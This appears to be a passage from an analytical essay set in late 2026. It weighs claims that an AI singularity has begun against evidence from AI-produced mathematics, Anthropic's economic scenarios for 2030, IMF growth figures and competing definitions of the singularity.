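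The best evidence for the version of the claim about science comes from mathematics. In October OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, on more than 370 unsolved problems. Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through them. If the results are sound, machines are producing mathematics faster than people can absorb it. In late November the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Their proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof stands, it is much stronger evidence than the number of incorporations.

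It is still a sign from an unusual field. A proof needs no laboratory, and software can check it in hours, so an AI system can try and fail a million times at little cost. A drug has to go through trials in people, which can't go faster than people fall ill and recover. Cunningham and his coauthors made the same distinction between tasks with a quick automatic test and the rest of the economy. Clark seems to accept it to some extent, since he also told his audience that the world needed much more computing, electricity and scientific experimentation. All of those take money and time, so his loop depends on investment as well as research.

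Clark said the singularity had begun, but that the pace of science as a whole "will speed up" in the coming years. In May, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026), he had suggested that AI might be able to develop its own successors by the end of 2028. EFE's *Anthropic aboga por compartir mecanismos de seguridad a falta de regulación común* (2026) lists him among 22 signatories of an article asking governments to prevent "an intelligence explosion". These statements imply that he thought the singularity had started but the intelligence explosion Good described had not.

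The AI researcher Paul Christiano held a similar view of the timing. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he predicted much faster gains within a year or two, as AI started to automate AI research the way it had already automated mathematics. He used this prediction to argue for slowing down. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

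What AI was already contributing to AI research in 2026 is harder to establish. The 22 signatories stressed that automatic processes, and no longer people, were producing the code used to develop AI, which they said was new since the year before. But writing code is only part of the research. In November OpenAI published a different measure, the perplexity of its models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower number is better. Zvi, in *AI #197*, notes that OpenAI offered it as a way to track and pace progress. A faster fall in perplexity would show that models were improving faster but not why, because larger training runs and better ideas, whether from people or machines, both lower it. Separating the research loop from the investment loop would require the spending figures that Cunningham's group had asked the companies for.

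Clark, like Stripe's founders, had a commercial interest in what he said. EFE, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Anthropic's revenue had risen 45 percent in the third quarter to $16.8 billion and that the company was preparing to list its shares in November. A claim that AI is about to transform the economy helps such a listing. But he also asked for common rules and for technology to slow AI down. At a panel the day before the lecture, covered in Associated Press' *IMF-World Bank Meetings Focus on Global Risks and Potential Benefits of AI* (2026), he compared the industry to Formula 1 at night, possibly without brakes. That comparison is unlikely to attract cautious investors, so the listing probably doesn't explain everything he said.

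### Anthropic's three economies of 2030

For the economic consequences, Clark used a model by Anthropic's own economists. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates how AI would affect the US economy by 2030 under different assumptions. Two of its five authors, Anton Korinek and Charles Jones, had helped develop the growth theory of the previous decade.

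Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* models a job as a bundle of tasks, using a nurse as its example. AI can help her draft discharge instructions and might chart patients' vital signs by itself, but it can't bathe a patient. It may also give her new work, such as checking how well an AI system sorts incoming patients by urgency. Every task happens many times a day across the country, and AI can handle some of those instances while people handle the rest.

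Five inputs describe AI in production:

- the share of all tasks that AI can affect
- how often people and firms actually use it for those tasks
- how much cheaper it makes each one
- how much of the use replaces a worker instead of helping one
- how many new tasks appear for each task automated

Two more describe the labour market, where wages adjust slowly and people find it hard to change occupation. AI affects only knowledge work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ about 62 percent of workers. Robots don't improve.

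In the middle scenario, for example, AI affects 30 percent of tasks and people use it 40 percent of the time, so it performs 0.30 × 0.40, or 12 percent, of the economy's work. It lowers the cost of that work by 0.45 in logarithmic terms, or about 36 percent. Wages are 60 percent of income, so productivity rises by roughly

0.60 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3 percent. Yet output in this scenario is 8.3 percent higher than without AI. Most of the difference comes from investment. Automated tasks need machines, the return on capital rises, and by the paper's formulas the country ends up with about 14 percent more capital than it would otherwise have had. The economists therefore get more growth from the additional capital than from the cheaper tasks that attracted it.

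The table combines results from the paper, Anthropic's summary and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI performs | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Output at 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
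| Annual growth (2% without AI) | Under half a point higher | About twice the normal rate | 15.4% |
| Pay in knowledge work | Slightly lower than without AI | Roughly flat | 11.5% lower than without AI |
| Pay in other work | Slightly higher than without AI | Rises | 34% higher than without AI |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | Up 0.1 points | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |

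In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five knowledge workers is unemployed. Electricians and nurses do well because the economy needs more of their work and not enough people can retrain in time. Workers' total earnings are about what they would have been without AI, but according to The State of AI, capital owners' income is 81 percent higher.

Anthropic says the economy doubles every 4.5 years in this scenario, but that figure requires continuous compounding. Statisticians report growth from one year to the next, and output that grows 15.4 percent a year by that measure doubles in 4.8 years. The rate also applies only to the final year, since almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027.

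Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and state that the scenarios are not predictions. They surveyed 10,980 American adults. The median answers gave results close to the substantial scenario, and about a tenth of respondents held views in line with the extreme one. The survey measures what people expect and has little bearing on whether they are right.

Clark told his audience that $44 trillion "sounds very outlandish, I know". It is 44 percent more than the current $30.77 trillion, though news reports described the increase as almost 50 percent. About 9 percentage points of the increase would happen without AI.

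A bigger problem is that Clark presented the number alongside the acceleration of science, and said that such growth would require new industries and inventions. In the model, almost all the growth comes from machines doing existing office work rather than from science. Research receives a fixed share of output, so a third more output means a third more research. With the diminishing returns the economists assume, that would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but this takes decades, and by 2030 the stock is only 0.6 percent higher. The authors state that their model "cannot generate the singularities" of earlier growth theory, because it leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. More than one reviewer told them that they might be underestimating how far AI could speed up technological progress. Clark evidently thinks so too, in which case his forecast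 needs a different model.

The scenarios also cannot help decide whether technology or the economy comes first. Anthropic writes that the extreme case would probably require self-improving AI and rapid adoption by business, but both are assumptions. The economists choose how capable AI will be in each year, and the model calculates the effects on jobs and output. In the model, those effects do not change how fast AI improves.

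The extreme scenario also depends on an enormous amount of investment. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the return on capital. If capital's total income is 81 percent higher than in an economy without AI, the capital stock must be about 56 percent larger. They put the capital stock at about 3.5 times yearly output, so the addition would be worth some $65 trillion. Building it over four years would take roughly $16 trillion a year, about half of current annual American output. The five largest American technology companies were on course to double their investment in 2026, to about $760 billion. The paper does not model saving, and allows for some of the money to come from abroad, but it is hard to see who could supply so much so quickly. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and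 this calculation tends to support them. Others objected that the modest scenario understates what the data already show.

### Spending on AI and output from AI

The IMF expected world output to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026. According to EFE, the IMF thought investment in AI was sustaining growth despite the effects of war in the Middle East. So AI was already affecting the world economy, but mostly through investment.

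Building a data centre adds to that year's output even if its computers later turn out to be useless. The contribution to growth depends on how much such spending changes from the year before. The big five companies planned to invest about $380 billion more in 2026 than in 2025. World output is somewhat above $100 trillion, so this increase adds less than 0.4 percentage points to world growth. If the companies spent the same amount in 2027, this spending would add nothing to growth that year. The effect is proportionally larger for the United States alone, but imported chips have to be subtracted from it.

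Estimates of the extra output that AI makes possible are small. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, said that AI could add up to half a percentage point a year to world growth if governments managed it well. Raising growth from 3.1 to 3.6 percent a year would shorten the time the world economy takes to double from about 23 years to just under 20. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had estimated that AI would add between 0.25 and 0.6 points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Acemoglu (2026), in *Do we need to redirect AI*, a presentation for the World Bank, gives reasons to doubt even gains of that size. One is business stealing: a firm that uses AI to win customers from a rival increases its own revenue but may add nothing to total output. A good deal of the revenue of Stripe's fast-growing customers could have been won from rivals in this way.

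Stanford's indicators, the successors to Nordhaus's tests, still showed American output and productivity growing at ordinary rates in July. Korinek and colleagues describe the effects on the labour market so far as relatively muted, although people were using AI much more. They say this could mean either that the effects will stay modest or that the economy is at the very beginning of something extreme. Their scenarios barely diverge before 2028, so no one could tell from 2026 data which explanation is right, even if the model were exactly right.

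Slow adoption is the usual explanation for the gap between what AI can do and what it has done to output. In *FP! Week In Review #41*, from the newsletter fasterplease, the writer Sebastian Mallaby calls the technology's advance extraordinary but expects companies to take a while to reorganise around it. He thinks programming has already changed, while law and call centres are only beginning to. Doubts about explosive growth don't always come from doubts about the technology. The same newsletter accepts that superintelligence could arrive soon, but finds one popular scenario, with growth of 50 percent in 2032, economically absurd.

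Customer spending is a rough measure of AI adoption. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $67 billion a year, or 0.2 percent of American output, though some of it came from other countries. That is remarkable for a company of its age, but it is less than a tenth of what the five big technology companies were investing, which means that most of the expected return on AI had yet to arrive.

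### The same data under different definitions

Whether the singularity had begun by the end of 2026 depends heavily on whose definition one applies.

| Definition | What it requires | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Machines that design better machines, with people falling far behind | Not yet, though Clark and Christiano expected something like it within about two years |
| Vinge | Intelligence greater than human | Arguable in parts of mathematics, not in general |
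| Clark, as Kahn reports him | Science moving too fast for people to follow | Arguable in mathematics |
| Kurzweil's claim about growth | The growth rate doubles about every decade | No; the world is growing at 3.1 percent |
| Hanson | World output doubling within weeks or months | No; it doubles in about 23 years |
| Nordhaus | Growth above 20 percent a year | No |
| Chace | Most people unable to find paid work | No; the IMF expects AI's net effect on jobs to be positive |
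| Stripe | A large change in long-run business trends | Yes, in Stripe's own data |
| Shalizi | The industrial revolution | Yes, and it ended in 1918 |

Anthropic's extreme scenario would not meet the main economic definitions either. Its 15.4 percent growth is below Nordhaus's 20 percent threshold and about half the 30 percent that many growth economists call explosive. The economy would double every 4.8 years, growing about three times as fast as in Hanson's industrial mode, which is a far smaller jump than either of the earlier ones he identified. Unemployment of 12 percent would be consistent with a severe recession but far short of Chace's end of paid work. Clark's description of the scenario as "singularity-esque" seems about right.

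People who judge by scientific progress that the singularity has begun could still be right even though economic growth is ordinary. Korinek's slides on the symptoms of an AI take-off, which the Bank of England has published, put rapid progress in sciences other than AI early. The value of mental work falls next, then robots lower the value of physical work, and rapid economic growth comes last. If this order is right, results like the proofs of 2026 should appear first, while world growth is still at a rate like the current 3.1 percent. But the same pattern would appear if AI had become superb at mathematics and little else had changed. Fields such as biology and materials, where researchers have to run experiments to check AI's answers, should be the first to show which explanation is right.
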